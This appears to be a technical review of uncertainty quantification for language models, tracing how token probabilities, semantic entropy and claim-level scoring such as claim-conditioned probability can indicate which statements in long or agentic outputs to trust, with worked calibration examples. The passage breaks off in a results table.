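# From token-level uncertainty to claim-level trust in long agentic outputs

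## What does a language model reveal about its uncertainty, and what do its users need to know?

Uncertainty quantification for language models means assigning a model's output a number that indicates how likely the output is to be right. Most early work concerned short answers to single questions. Language models now also write long reports and run as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps using outside tools. Their users want to know which statements to check and which actions to stop, but the model's own signals are numbers it computes for each word or piece of a word, and none of them applies to a whole statement or action.

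### From one token to the next

Each of these words or pieces of words is a token. Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", the example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026). The model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, using a formula known as the softmax:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

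The temperature setting $T$ concentrates probability on the most likely tokens when it is below 1 and spreads it more evenly when it is above 1. The software draws one token from the resulting distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Suppose the model gives 0.90 to "Berlin", 0.05 to "the" and 0.05 to "a". The token probability is the probability the model gave to the token it produced, given all the text before it, so if it produces "Berlin", the token probability is 0.90. Providers that share this number usually report its natural logarithm, here −0.105, so values nearer to zero mean higher probability. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives the example of a Google model classifying the sentiment of a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. The answer "Neutral" has a log probability of −0.0214 (about 98%), and the runner-up "Positive" has −4.82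 (under 1%).

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

The entropy for the three candidates above is 0.39 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If the model had given each of them a probability of one third, it would be 1.10 nats. Some of that spread may be harmless, since "the" could begin "the city of Berlin".

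Behind the probabilities lie the hidden states. A model consists of layers, and at each layer every token position has its own vector of numbers, the hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the passage from one layer to the next as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the second comes from a small network that works on each position separately. In models that generate text this way, attention uses no later positions, so only the last position, "is", has access to the whole phrase. Its final hidden state produces the scores for the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) analyzes Gaperon, a model with 32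 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. That makes about 131,000 numbers per token position, compared with a single token probability. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on these vectors to predict a property such as "this is false".

### Who can read the signals

Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, separate white-box methods, which use token probabilities or hidden states, from black-box methods, which use only the text. For many of the strongest commercial models, developers can now use only black-box methods. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities whenever the model's reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface to the Claude models that ignores such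 requests and always leaves the result field empty. Google offered log probabilities but stopped providing them on newer models about a year later. Dong announced the feature in July 2025 for models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a developer later asked about its absence from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash (J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply on Google's forum said that 3.X models no longer return log probabilities.

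Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and read all of its token probabilities and hidden states. Some hosted services also return part of the distribution. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried the models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log probabilities, for the top 5 to 20 candidates at each token. When they repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log probability of a given token fluctuated around its average, which they attribute to other requests in the same batch and to differences between machines. Most of what is known about token probabilities and hidden states therefore comes from open-weight models, and a user of a closed model has to rely on repeated samples or on the confidence the model states in words.

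### What an agent does

An agent runs in a loop. The model reasons about the task and writes a tool call, a structured request with a function name and arguments. An ordinary program executes the call and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result and continues. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, describe an airline agent that first asks for the user's ID, then queries a database, then has to decide whether to finalise a booking or ask about dates and budget. They write turn $i$ of such a run as

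$$A_i \sim P(\cdot \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}), \qquad O_i \sim P(\cdot \mid A_i, E_i)$$

where $A$ is an action, $O$ an observation (a tool's result or a user's message) and $E$ the state of the environment. The state has two parts: the log of everything so far, which the model can read in full, and the database, which it can see only through its tools. Two things follow that have no counterpart in answering a single question. Some of the uncertainty concerns facts outside the model, and the agent can reduce it by asking or looking up.

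People judge such a run at several levels. The table's example is an agent that books a flight to Berlin and writes a short travel brief.

| Unit | Definition | Example | What the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span | A run of consecutive tokens | The date "14 May" in the brief | Is this detail right? |
| Claim | One short statement that can be true or false on its own | "The airport opened in 2019" | Is it true? |
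| Step | One unit of the agent's work: a piece of reasoning, a part of a plan or an action | Deciding to search direct flights only | Is it sound, given what the agent has seen? |
| Tool call | A request to an outside program, with a function name and arguments | A booking call with flight number and date | Is it safe to run? |
| Trajectory | The full record of one run, with reasoning, actions and results | Everything from the request to the confirmation | Did the user get the right flight? |

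In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested three families of methods built for single answers on whole trajectories, using five models and four tool-use datasets. They found the transfer "often useful but uneven" and recommend validating each method again on trajectories.

### Why the levels do not match

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the model's maximum output as 128,000 tokens. Even a far shorter report has thousands of token scores, and the answer to the reader's question usually depends on only a handful of them. If every token in a 2,000-token report had a probability of 0.99 except one digit in a date, which had 0.30, that digit would lower the mean only from 0.9900 to 0.9897. The product of the probabilities would be less than two in a billion even without the doubtful digit, because it is the chance of producing that exact wording, and any long text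 has many acceptable wordings.

Picking out the right tokens helps only to a limited extent, because each token's probability is conditional on the preceding text, whether or not that text is true. Shorinwa and colleagues describe a case where an early token is wrong and everything after it is highly probable given the mistake. For example, a brief that has named the wrong airport can continue with directions from that airport, all in high-probability tokens.

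Agents add text that the model did not write, such as tool results. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the noise in a tool or an environment cannot be estimated by examining the model. If a database returns a stale fare, for example, the model may copy it with a token probability close to 1. Token probabilities are even less informative about whether a command is safe. A high probability on the tokens of a delete command indicates that the command is the expected continuation, but not whether the folder has a backup. Lin and colleagues also note that two sampled sentences are equivalent if they mean the same thing, whereas the equivalence of two actions also depends on their consequences for the task.

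### When is a score any good?

Suppose some method has nonetheless produced one score per claim. A score is calibrated if it matches how often claims with that score are true, so that about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true. Formally, with $Y = 1$ for a true claim and $c$ for its score, $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$ for every value $p$ that the score takes. Three measures dominate the literature.

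Expected calibration error (ECE) groups claims into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of true claims, weighting each bin by its number of claims. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - Y_i)^2$. Lower is better for both. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing.

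Here are five claims from the travel brief, three true and two false, with invented scores from three methods. The ECE uses two bins, from 0.6 up to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1.

| Claim | True? | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | Yes | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| The Berlin Wall fell in 1989 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Berlin Brandenburg Airport opened in 2019 | No | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
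| The river Spree flows through Berlin | Yes | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Berlin hosted the 1932 Summer Olympics | No | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| **ECE** | | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.227 | 0.365 | 0.240 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

For Method A, the upper bin holds four claims with a mean score of 0.875, of which 75% are true, a gap of 0.125. The lower bin holds one false claim scored at 0.60, a gap of 0.60. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the five claims (four fifths and one fifth) gives a total of 0.22. Method A scores the true claim above the false one in five of the six possible true-false pairs. In the sixth, it scores the airport claim above the river claim.

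Method B ranks the claims perfectly but is badly miscalibrated: its mean score is 0.97, while only 60% of the claims are true. Scores often cluster near the top in practice. Shorinwa and colleagues report that when models state their confidence in words, the figures mostly fall between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. Method C gives every claim the same score, the overall share of claims that are true. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users decide which claims to check first. Its Brier score is still better than Method B's, because the Brier score heavily penalises high scores on false claims.

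Which failure matters depends on how the scores are used. An editor with time to check only two claims should do best with Method B, because it gives the two false claims the lowest scores. A program that accepts every claim scored 0.90 or more, the kind of threshold Dong suggests for classification, would accept all five claims under Method B and only the two safe ones under Method A. Labelled examples could in principle correct Method B's scores by mapping them to lower values without changing their order, but no such mapping can rank the claims under Method C.

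The measures have weaknesses. ECE depends on how claims are binned. With bins narrow enough to hold one claim each, Method A's error rises from 0.22 to 0.36, and Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change how methods rank. AUROC can be high for a score that only tracks length, if long outputs are wrong more often. It can also be high because a score separates easy tasks from hard ones. Within-task AUROC prevents this by comparing only successful and failed runs of the same task.

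### Wording and meaning

Token-level entropy mixes doubt about facts with indifference about phrasing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed to separate the two with semantic entropy, which is entropy computed over the meanings of several sampled answers. Asked for the capital of France, a model in their example answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94 nats. The first two mean the same, so their probabilities add up to 0.9, and the entropy over the two remaining meanings is 0.33. (The paper's own table prints 0.31 and 0.16, which are these values divided by the number of distinct answers.)

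Kuhn and colleagues use an entailment model to decide which answers mean the same thing. The model labels one sentence as implying, contradicting or being neutral towards another. They put two answers in the same group only if each implies the other in the context of the question. They checked this test against 300 pairs of answers that they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another.

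A simpler version of semantic entropy needs no token probabilities. *HalluScan* (2026) estimates the probability of a meaning as its share of the samples, so if nine answers out of ten mean Paris, that meaning gets 0.9. The method therefore works on closed models, but it requires generating every answer several times. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used ten samples per question and compared methods over 30 combinations of task and model. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The simpler version, which counts samples, did about as well as semantic entropy.

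The models in that comparison are old now, but the limits the experiments exposed come from the method. In one case, the entailment test treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers, so a correct answer about a launch date was scored as uncertain. More seriously, the method misses errors that a model makes every time. If the model learned from its training data that the airport opened in 2019, ten samples will agree on 2019 and the semantic entropy will be zero. The method is also suited to sentences that express a single proposition, so Farquhar and colleagues had to break GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims before they could apply it.

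## How is a long answer split into claims that can be scored?

Researchers break a long answer into atomic claims before they score it because, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes, a whole output is often too coarse to judge for correctness and a single token is too small to carry a meaning. *VeriFact* (2025), a paper on checking clinical text against health records, defines an atomic claim as a phrase or sentence with a subject, a predicate and an object that makes a single assertion and cannot be divided into more basic claims.

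Sewon Min and colleagues made this approach standard in 2023 with FActScore, which splits a generated biography into atomic claims, compares each one with Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) links each claim to the tokens that express it, so that the claim can be scored from the model's own probabilities without an outside source.

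### Cutting up one sentence

Current pipelines use a language model to split an answer into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer with a few worked examples and told it to write one fact per line, normally as subject, verb and object. Their instructions also ruled out pronouns as subjects, so "He was born in 1930" became "Michael Collins was born in 1930". In a second pass, they had the model label each claim objective or subjective, and they kept only the objective ones because no source can settle a subjective claim, such as whether a mountain is beautiful.

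One worked example is a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins that yields eight claims. A shorter variant, with a pronoun, is "He was a test pilot and the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969."

| | Claim | Words that express it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Michael Collins was a test pilot | test pilot |
| 2 | Michael Collins was a Command Module Pilot | Command Module Pilot |
| 3 | Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 | Command Module Pilot, Apollo 11 |
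| 4 | Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 | Command Module Pilot, Apollo 11, 1969 |

Claims 2, 3 and 4 are nested, like the last three in the original example, and they share tokens, so one wrong detail can make several claims false. A wrong year would make only claim 4 false, but a wrong mission would make claims 3 and 4 false. If the model had written "Lunar Module Pilot", which was Buzz Aldrin's role, three of the four claims would be false. The share of true claims would therefore be 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on which detail was wrong.

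Collins's name is missing from the right-hand column because the sentence refers to him only as "He". If the model has confused Collins with another astronaut, the uncertain tokens may be in an earlier sentence, and a score computed from this sentence alone can miss them.

### Getting back to the tokens

To find the right-hand column automatically, Fadeeva and colleagues gave ChatGPT a claim and its source sentence and asked for the words that help derive the claim, in their original order. They then used the model's probabilities at those positions to compute a score they call claim-conditioned probability. The matching failed when ChatGPT declined to answer or listed words that were not in the text. This happened for about 5% of the claims from Vicuna 13b, an open model from 2023, and they left those claims out of the evaluation. Such failures are more likely with an extractor that paraphrases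 freely, because "piloted" in a claim has no literal match in a text that has "flew the command module".

The mapping also lets a program highlight doubtful text. Fadeeva and colleagues leave a token unmarked if it belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim. In the Collins sentence, if only claim 4 looks unreliable, the program marks just "1969". If claims 3 and 4 both look unreliable, it marks "Apollo 11" and "1969", even when only the mission is wrong.

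Several newer pipelines skip this step. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the extractor write self-contained claims of at most 15 words. For open models they average the log probabilities of the claim's tokens, and for closed models they use the confidence the model states in words. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) turn each claim into a question so that they can apply methods built for short answers. They run the splitter twice because the first pass often leaves several facts in one claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model reason first, then list atomic claims with a confidence for each, and only then write the final answer from that list. The answer could still depart from the list.

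The choice of text to give the extractor also matters. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. When Abbasli and colleagues extracted claims from all of it, they got many intermediate claims with poorly calibrated confidence, and averaging these diluted the signal from the final answer. They recommend extracting claims only from the final answer.

### Three design choices

Bouchard and colleagues describe the methods in this field as combinations of three choices.

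| Stage | Choice | Options they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | How large is a unit? | A sentence or an atomic claim |
| Unit scoring | What is the unit compared with, and how? | Whole sampled answers, the most similar unit in each sample, repeated answers to a question about the unit, or a graph linking claims to the samples that imply them |
| Aggregation | How do the unit scores become one score for the answer? | Mean, minimum, geometric mean, rank-weighted mean, or the mean after removing low-scoring claims |

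The tests covered five models, each on 500 biographies and 400 science and geography questions. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, the best claim-level score separated right from wrong better than the best sentence-level score, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80 against 0.57 to 0.72. The two tasks differ in difficulty, because one false part makes a whole sentence wrong. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences. Scoring claims also takes more computation, because there are about five per sentence. Comparing each claim with ten sampled answers took about 250 comparisons per answer, against 50 for sentences.

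The plain mean did best overall for the last stage. Taking the minimum instead lowered the correlation with the answer's factuality by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. Bouchard and colleagues say the minimum can still be useful in high-risk settings, where finding any unsupported claim matters more than estimating the average.

### Where the splitting goes wrong

Two members of the same team manually checked 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 needed surrounding text to make sense, and three claims were missing from the lists. The error rate was low, but the answers were short and encyclopedic. An agent's report probably gives an extractor more chances to lose the context, because it uses phrases such as "the second option" or "this fare".

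To restore context, the extractor must add words, and it may add something the text does not support. *TriQua* (2026) compares extraction systems on whether their claims stand alone and whether the source text implies them. VeriScore did best on the first test but had lower rates on the second.

Claims can also be too coarse. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) examined misclassified claims and found repeated cases where the extractor did not split a statement with several parts, and the verifier accepted the whole statement on evidence for only some of them.

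The opposite problem appears when a method turns claims into questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Asked for Ryan's profession, a model could correctly answer comedian, writer or presenter, so disagreement among its answers doesn't indicate an error. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this but reveals the answer. The original sentence lists all of Ryan's professions, and a question about the whole list has a single correct answer. This helps explain why their question-based scores mostly did better on sentences than on claims. The best unit size therefore depends on the scoring method.

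A less visible error, described in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), occurs when an extractor writes a claim that contradicts the passage but matches what the extractor learned in training. Suppose a travel brief gives 2019 as the year Berlin Brandenburg Airport opened. The extractor could write 2020, the correct year, and the checker would then approve a claim that isn't in the brief. The study did not measure how much such corrections change factuality scores. Mapping claims back to tokens might catch some of them, since "2020" occurs nowhere in the brief.

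### Splitting only some sentences

Splitting every sentence into claims is slow, so *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses an entailment model to choose which sentences to split. The method uses sampled answers rather than token probabilities. It samples five answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the first, which is the one being judged, with the other four answers. The entailment model gives each sentence average probabilities of being implied, contradicted or neither (neutral).

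- If implied or contradicted is the most likely label, the method keeps the sentence whole.
- If neutral is the most likely label and the probabilities of implied and contradicted differ by more than 0.1, it splits the sentence into atomic claims.
- If neutral is the most likely label and the difference is 0.1 or less, it skips the sentence as irrelevant.

Between 40% and 70% of the sentences were classified as neutral. The method split only about a quarter of the candidates that LUQ-Atomic, an older method, would have split, and cut total running time by about 60%.

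Luo and colleagues measured performance as the correlation between an answer's uncertainty and its FActScore, which should be strongly negative. On biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, their method reached −0.71, compared with −0.57 for LUQ-Atomic. On LongFact, a benchmark with 38 topics, their method reached −0.37 and LUQ-Atomic −0.33, and with Llama3-70B their method reached only −0.18. So far, the method is only modestly useful outside biographies.

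It is less clear where the gain comes from. Without the adaptive splitting, the correlation on GPT-4.1-mini's biographies weakened to −0.51. Luo and colleagues also credit a final step that groups the units by topic and gives larger topics more weight. Write $\gamma_{h,k}$ for the degree to which unit $h$ belongs to topic $k$, $M_k$ for the sum of these degrees over all units, $U(h)$ for the unit's uncertainty and $N$ for the number of units. Their formulas then combine to

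$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_k \frac{M_k}{\sum_j M_j}\cdot\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_h \gamma_{h,k}\,U(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h U(h)$$

because each unit's degrees add up to 1. The topics cancel out and leave the plain mean. Yet the reported correlation on LongFact falls from −0.37 to −0.20 without the grouping, so that difference must come from something the formulas leave out.

Skipping is also risky for a reader who wants every claim checked. If the model invents a detail in one answer and the other four never mention the subject, the entailment model may well label the sentence neutral, and the method may drop it. Luo and colleagues warn of a related failure in medical and legal text, where a general entailment model can label a contradiction as a neutral addition.

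### Where the truth labels come from

All of these results depend on labels that mark which claims are true, and in most studies a language model supplies them. For FActScore labels, the model is given a claim and a Wikipedia article and answers whether the article supports the claim. In the version Bouchard and colleagues used, the answer is "no" whether the article contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it, so a true fact missing from the article counts as an error. When they had GPT-4o regrade samples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had labeled, the two models' labels matched for 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences.

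Two models can agree and both be wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues compared FActScore labels with human ones on 100 claims by Vicuna 13b and found them accurate 77.2% of the time. FActScore accepted "Van Gogh was a pastor", which the human annotators rejected, and rejected a correct claim that Heisenberg had directed the Max Planck Institute. All five uncertainty scores they tested had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.04 higher against the human labels than against FActScore's.

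A short calculation shows why. Let $a$ be the share of claims labelled true that are really false, and $b$ the share of claims labelled false that are really true. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the scores within each class, a method with a real AUROC of $A$ will appear to have

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(A - 0.5)$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a real AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.71. Because most claims are true, the group labelled false is small, so a few true claims mislabelled as false are enough to make $b$ large.

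In a September 2026 audit, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues found this kind of mistake in TriviaQA, a standard trivia benchmark. They put 100 of its questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and had each model state a confidence with its answer. A program compared the answers with the accepted ones, and the team then inspected every answer marked wrong. Of these answers, four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the answer key gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles, while the model had correctly answered eight.

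The corrections raised measured accuracy by four points for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet. With one disputed question also removed, DeepSeek rose from 86% to 90.9% and Sonnet from 88% to 91.9%. The corrections had a proportionally larger effect on the errors, since 4 of DeepSeek's 13 supposed errors, excluding the disputed question, were correct answers. DeepSeek's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 on the corrected labels. By the formula above, it would have been about 0.82 on the original labels. A confident correct answer mislabeled as wrong looks like overconfidence, so the corrections also made both models appear better calibrated. The team checked only answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers marked right remain in the data.

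Results were worse for long text. DeepSeek Flash wrote five atomic claims about each of 20 people, and Sonnet 5 labelled them using Wikipedia. Sonnet 5 marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted, but the human check overturned 15 of those labels. The final count was 83 supported claims, 5 contradicted and 12 that could not be settled from the article. A yes-or-no grader like FActScore would have grouped those 12 with the 5 contradicted ones. Stated confidence averaged 0.92 on the supported claims and 0.83 on the contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.884, but each of the five contradicted claims has a fifth of the weight in that figure.

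## How are token probabilities turned into a score for one claim?

Extraction and matching link each claim to the tokens that express it, and each token has a probability. A formula combines these probabilities into one score. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey from November 2026, still describes such scores as the usual baselines for evaluating newer methods.

### Three simple formulas

Let $C$ be the positions of the claim's tokens, $p_j$ the token probability at position $j$ and $H_j$ the entropy there. Fadeeva and colleagues used three formulas as baselines in 2024:

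$$\text{product}=\prod_{j\in C}p_j \qquad \text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}\log p_j\Big) \qquad \text{maximum entropy}=\max_{j\in C}H_j$$

A high product of token probabilities indicates confidence, while high perplexity or entropy indicates doubt. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so ten tokens at 0.95 each give 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Maximum entropy depends only on the position where the model's distribution is most spread out. In preliminary tests, it clearly outperformed both average and minimum entropy.

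Suppose a travel brief contains the claim "Berlin Brandenburg Airport opened in 2019", and the model gave its five content words probabilities of 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.60. The product is 0.40 and the perplexity is 1.20. Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the alternatives. Suppose "opened" had three alternatives at 0.10 each ("launched", "began" and "debuted"), and "2019" had one, "2020", at 0.40. The entropy is then 0.94 nats at "opened" and 0.67 nats at "2019". Maximum entropy therefore picks out the verb, whose alternatives barely change the claim's meaning, instead of the incorrect year.

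Entropy is also harder to obtain than the other two scores, because it needs the whole distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) used GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek through interfaces that returned only the 20 most likely tokens. It assigned the remaining probability to a single "other" token, which probably makes its entropies slightly too low.

### What length does to a score

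If a claim has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the product of their probabilities is 0.60. For a claim with forty such tokens, the product is 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the short claim and reject the long one, even though every token in both has the same probability.

The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product with the geometric mean. Both claims then score 0.95. But averaging dilutes a single low-probability token in a claim, just as it does in a whole report. Take a 40-token claim in which 39 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one, a digit in a date, has 0.30. Its geometric mean is 0.96, higher than the 0.95 of the ten-token claim, which has no such token. The product ranks the two more usefully, giving the 40-token claim 0.20 and the ten-token claim 0.60.

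Normalisation can also give a claim a higher score when a detail is added, which is illogical. Among the claims about Michael Collins, "the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969" can be true only if "the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" is true, so it should never get the higher score. Suppose the three words of the job title have a joint probability of 0.90, "Apollo 11" also has 0.90 and "1969" has 0.99. Adding the year lowers the product from 0.81 to 0.80, as it should, but raises the geometric mean per word from 0.959 to 0.964, because 0.99 is above the previous mean. Part of the product's penalty for length is therefore justified, because a claim with more details has more ways to be wrong, but the penalty for words that add no detail is not.

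Most measurements of the length effect concern whole outputs. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) plotted uncertainty against length for translations, summaries and solutions to school mathematics problems. In German-to-English translation by Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty based on the product of token probabilities rose steeply with length, with a slope of 0.445 in normalised units. Perplexity and mean entropy fell with length, with slopes of −0.076 and −0.113, so length normalisation had slightly overcorrected. Translation quality barely changed with length in most of the paper's tests.

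Their correction fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score $u$ from the output length $L$, and keeps only what the line does not explain:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

When quality depends on length, they fit a second line to labelled examples and add that part of the trend back. They evaluated the correction with the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves as a user discards the most uncertain outputs (0 is random and 1 is the best possible). On translation, judged by a standard quality metric, the correction raised this ratio by an average of 0.09 for the product and 0.05 for perplexity. On the mathematics problems, it raised the ratio by 0.09 for perplexity but did not improve it for the product. Longer solutions were more often wrong there, so the product's bias against long outputs probably helped.

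*TokUR* (2025) reports the same pattern in detecting wrong mathematical reasoning, where normalising the log-likelihood lowered its AUROC on all three datasets. Self-Certainty, however, grows with every token unless it is averaged. Normalising it raised its AUROC on one of the datasets from 0.24, far worse than guessing, to 0.71. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026), normalisation had only small effects, in no consistent direction. There is no general answer to whether a score needs normalising.

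Length can also distort comparisons between methods. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that AUROC rankings become skewed whenever the uncertainty score and the correctness measure share a bias. If an automatic grader marks long answers down and the uncertainty score is higher for long answers, the score looks good without detecting any errors. Of the seven correctness measures they tested, a language-model judge was the least affected by length.

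### Doubt that has nothing to do with the facts

A low token probability means that the model could easily have written something else. Whether the alternative would have been a different fact is a separate matter. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that a single distribution mixes together:

- **Which claim to make next.** After "She graduated", the model may hesitate between the year and the field of study. Both could be correct.
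- **Which words to use.** It may hesitate between "art" and "painting".
- **Which fact to state.** It may hesitate between "painting", "acting" and "sculpture". Only this kind of hesitation suggests that the claim may be false.

A model can assign a very low probability to a valid answer. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 to pick a month and day uniformly at random, its answers had an average probability of only 0.028, yet every one was a valid date. When they asked it to flip a coin, it answered "heads" all ten times with a probability of almost 1. A token probability describes what the model is likely to write, and in both cases it differed from the chance of the event.

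Fadeeva and colleagues show the effect on fact-checking with a biography of the singer Madonna. The text wrongly credits her with 20 Grammy Awards, but the product score led the program to highlight a different claim, which was correct.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Their remedy, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), keeps only the third kind of uncertainty. It asks how likely the stated meaning is once the kind of claim is fixed. For a word $x_j$ and the text before it, $x_{<j}$, the definition of conditional probability gives

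$$\text{CCP}(x_j)=P(\text{meaning}\mid\text{claim type},x_{<j})=\frac{P(\text{meaning and claim type}\mid x_{<j})}{P(\text{claim type}\mid x_{<j})}$$

If each meaning belongs to only one type of claim, the numerator is the probability of the meaning. For example, "studied painting" is always a claim about a field of study. The probability of a meaning is the total probability of all the words that would express it, and the probability of a claim type is the total probability of all the words that would make a claim of that type.

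An entailment model sorts the words into these groups. The procedure for each content word is as follows:

1. Take the ten most likely words at that position, including the one the model wrote. Where a word consists of several tokens, a search over continuations completes it.
2. Put each alternative in place of the original word, keeping the earlier words of the same claim as context.
3. Have the entailment model compare the new version with the original. If the new version implies the original, the alternative has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, it is the same type of claim with a different fact. If it is neutral, it is another type of claim, and the method drops it.
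4. Divide the probability of the words with the same meaning by the probability of all the words that were not dropped.

$$\text{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{\sum_{k:\ \text{implies}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k:\ \text{implies or contradicts}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}$$

Function words such as "the" automatically get 1. The score for the claim is the product over its words, and the reported uncertainty is 1 minus that product. (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes the entailment model as splitting the text into claims, but in the original method GPT-4 does the splitting and the entailment model only compares words.)

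Suppose the model has written that someone studied painting, with these invented probabilities:

| Possible next word | Probability | Label | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 0.45 | Implies | Top and bottom |
| art | 0.15 | Implies | Top and bottom |
| acting, sculpture | 0.20 | Contradicts | Bottom only |
| abroad, briefly | 0.20 | Neutral | Neither |

The score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, although the token probability was only 0.45. In the airport claim, the three alternative verbs mean the same as "opened", so that word's score rises from 0.70 to 1. The score for "2019" stays at 0.60 because "2020" contradicts it, so the remaining doubt is about the year rather than the verb.

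The score depends on the labels. Read strictly, "art" is neutral, since people can study art without painting, and the score would then be 0.45/0.65 = 0.69. Errors that raise the score are more dangerous. If the entailment model labelled "acting" and "sculpture" neutral, they would drop out of the denominator and the score would be 1, hiding real doubt about the fact.

Semantic entropy also merges different wordings of one meaning, but it does not remove uncertainty about which claim to make, and it needs several sampled answers. CCP needs only one answer, plus the probabilities of the alternatives to each word.

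### The biography experiment

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 100 famous people, generated by seven models in four languages. FActScore supplied the labels for English, and human annotators labelled between 146 and 1,603 claims for each of the other languages. Besides the three simple formulas, they included P(True), which asks the model whether its own claim is true and uses the probability of the answer "True". The AUROCs were:

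| Model and language | CCP | Product | Perplexity | Maximum entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b, English | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13b, English | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
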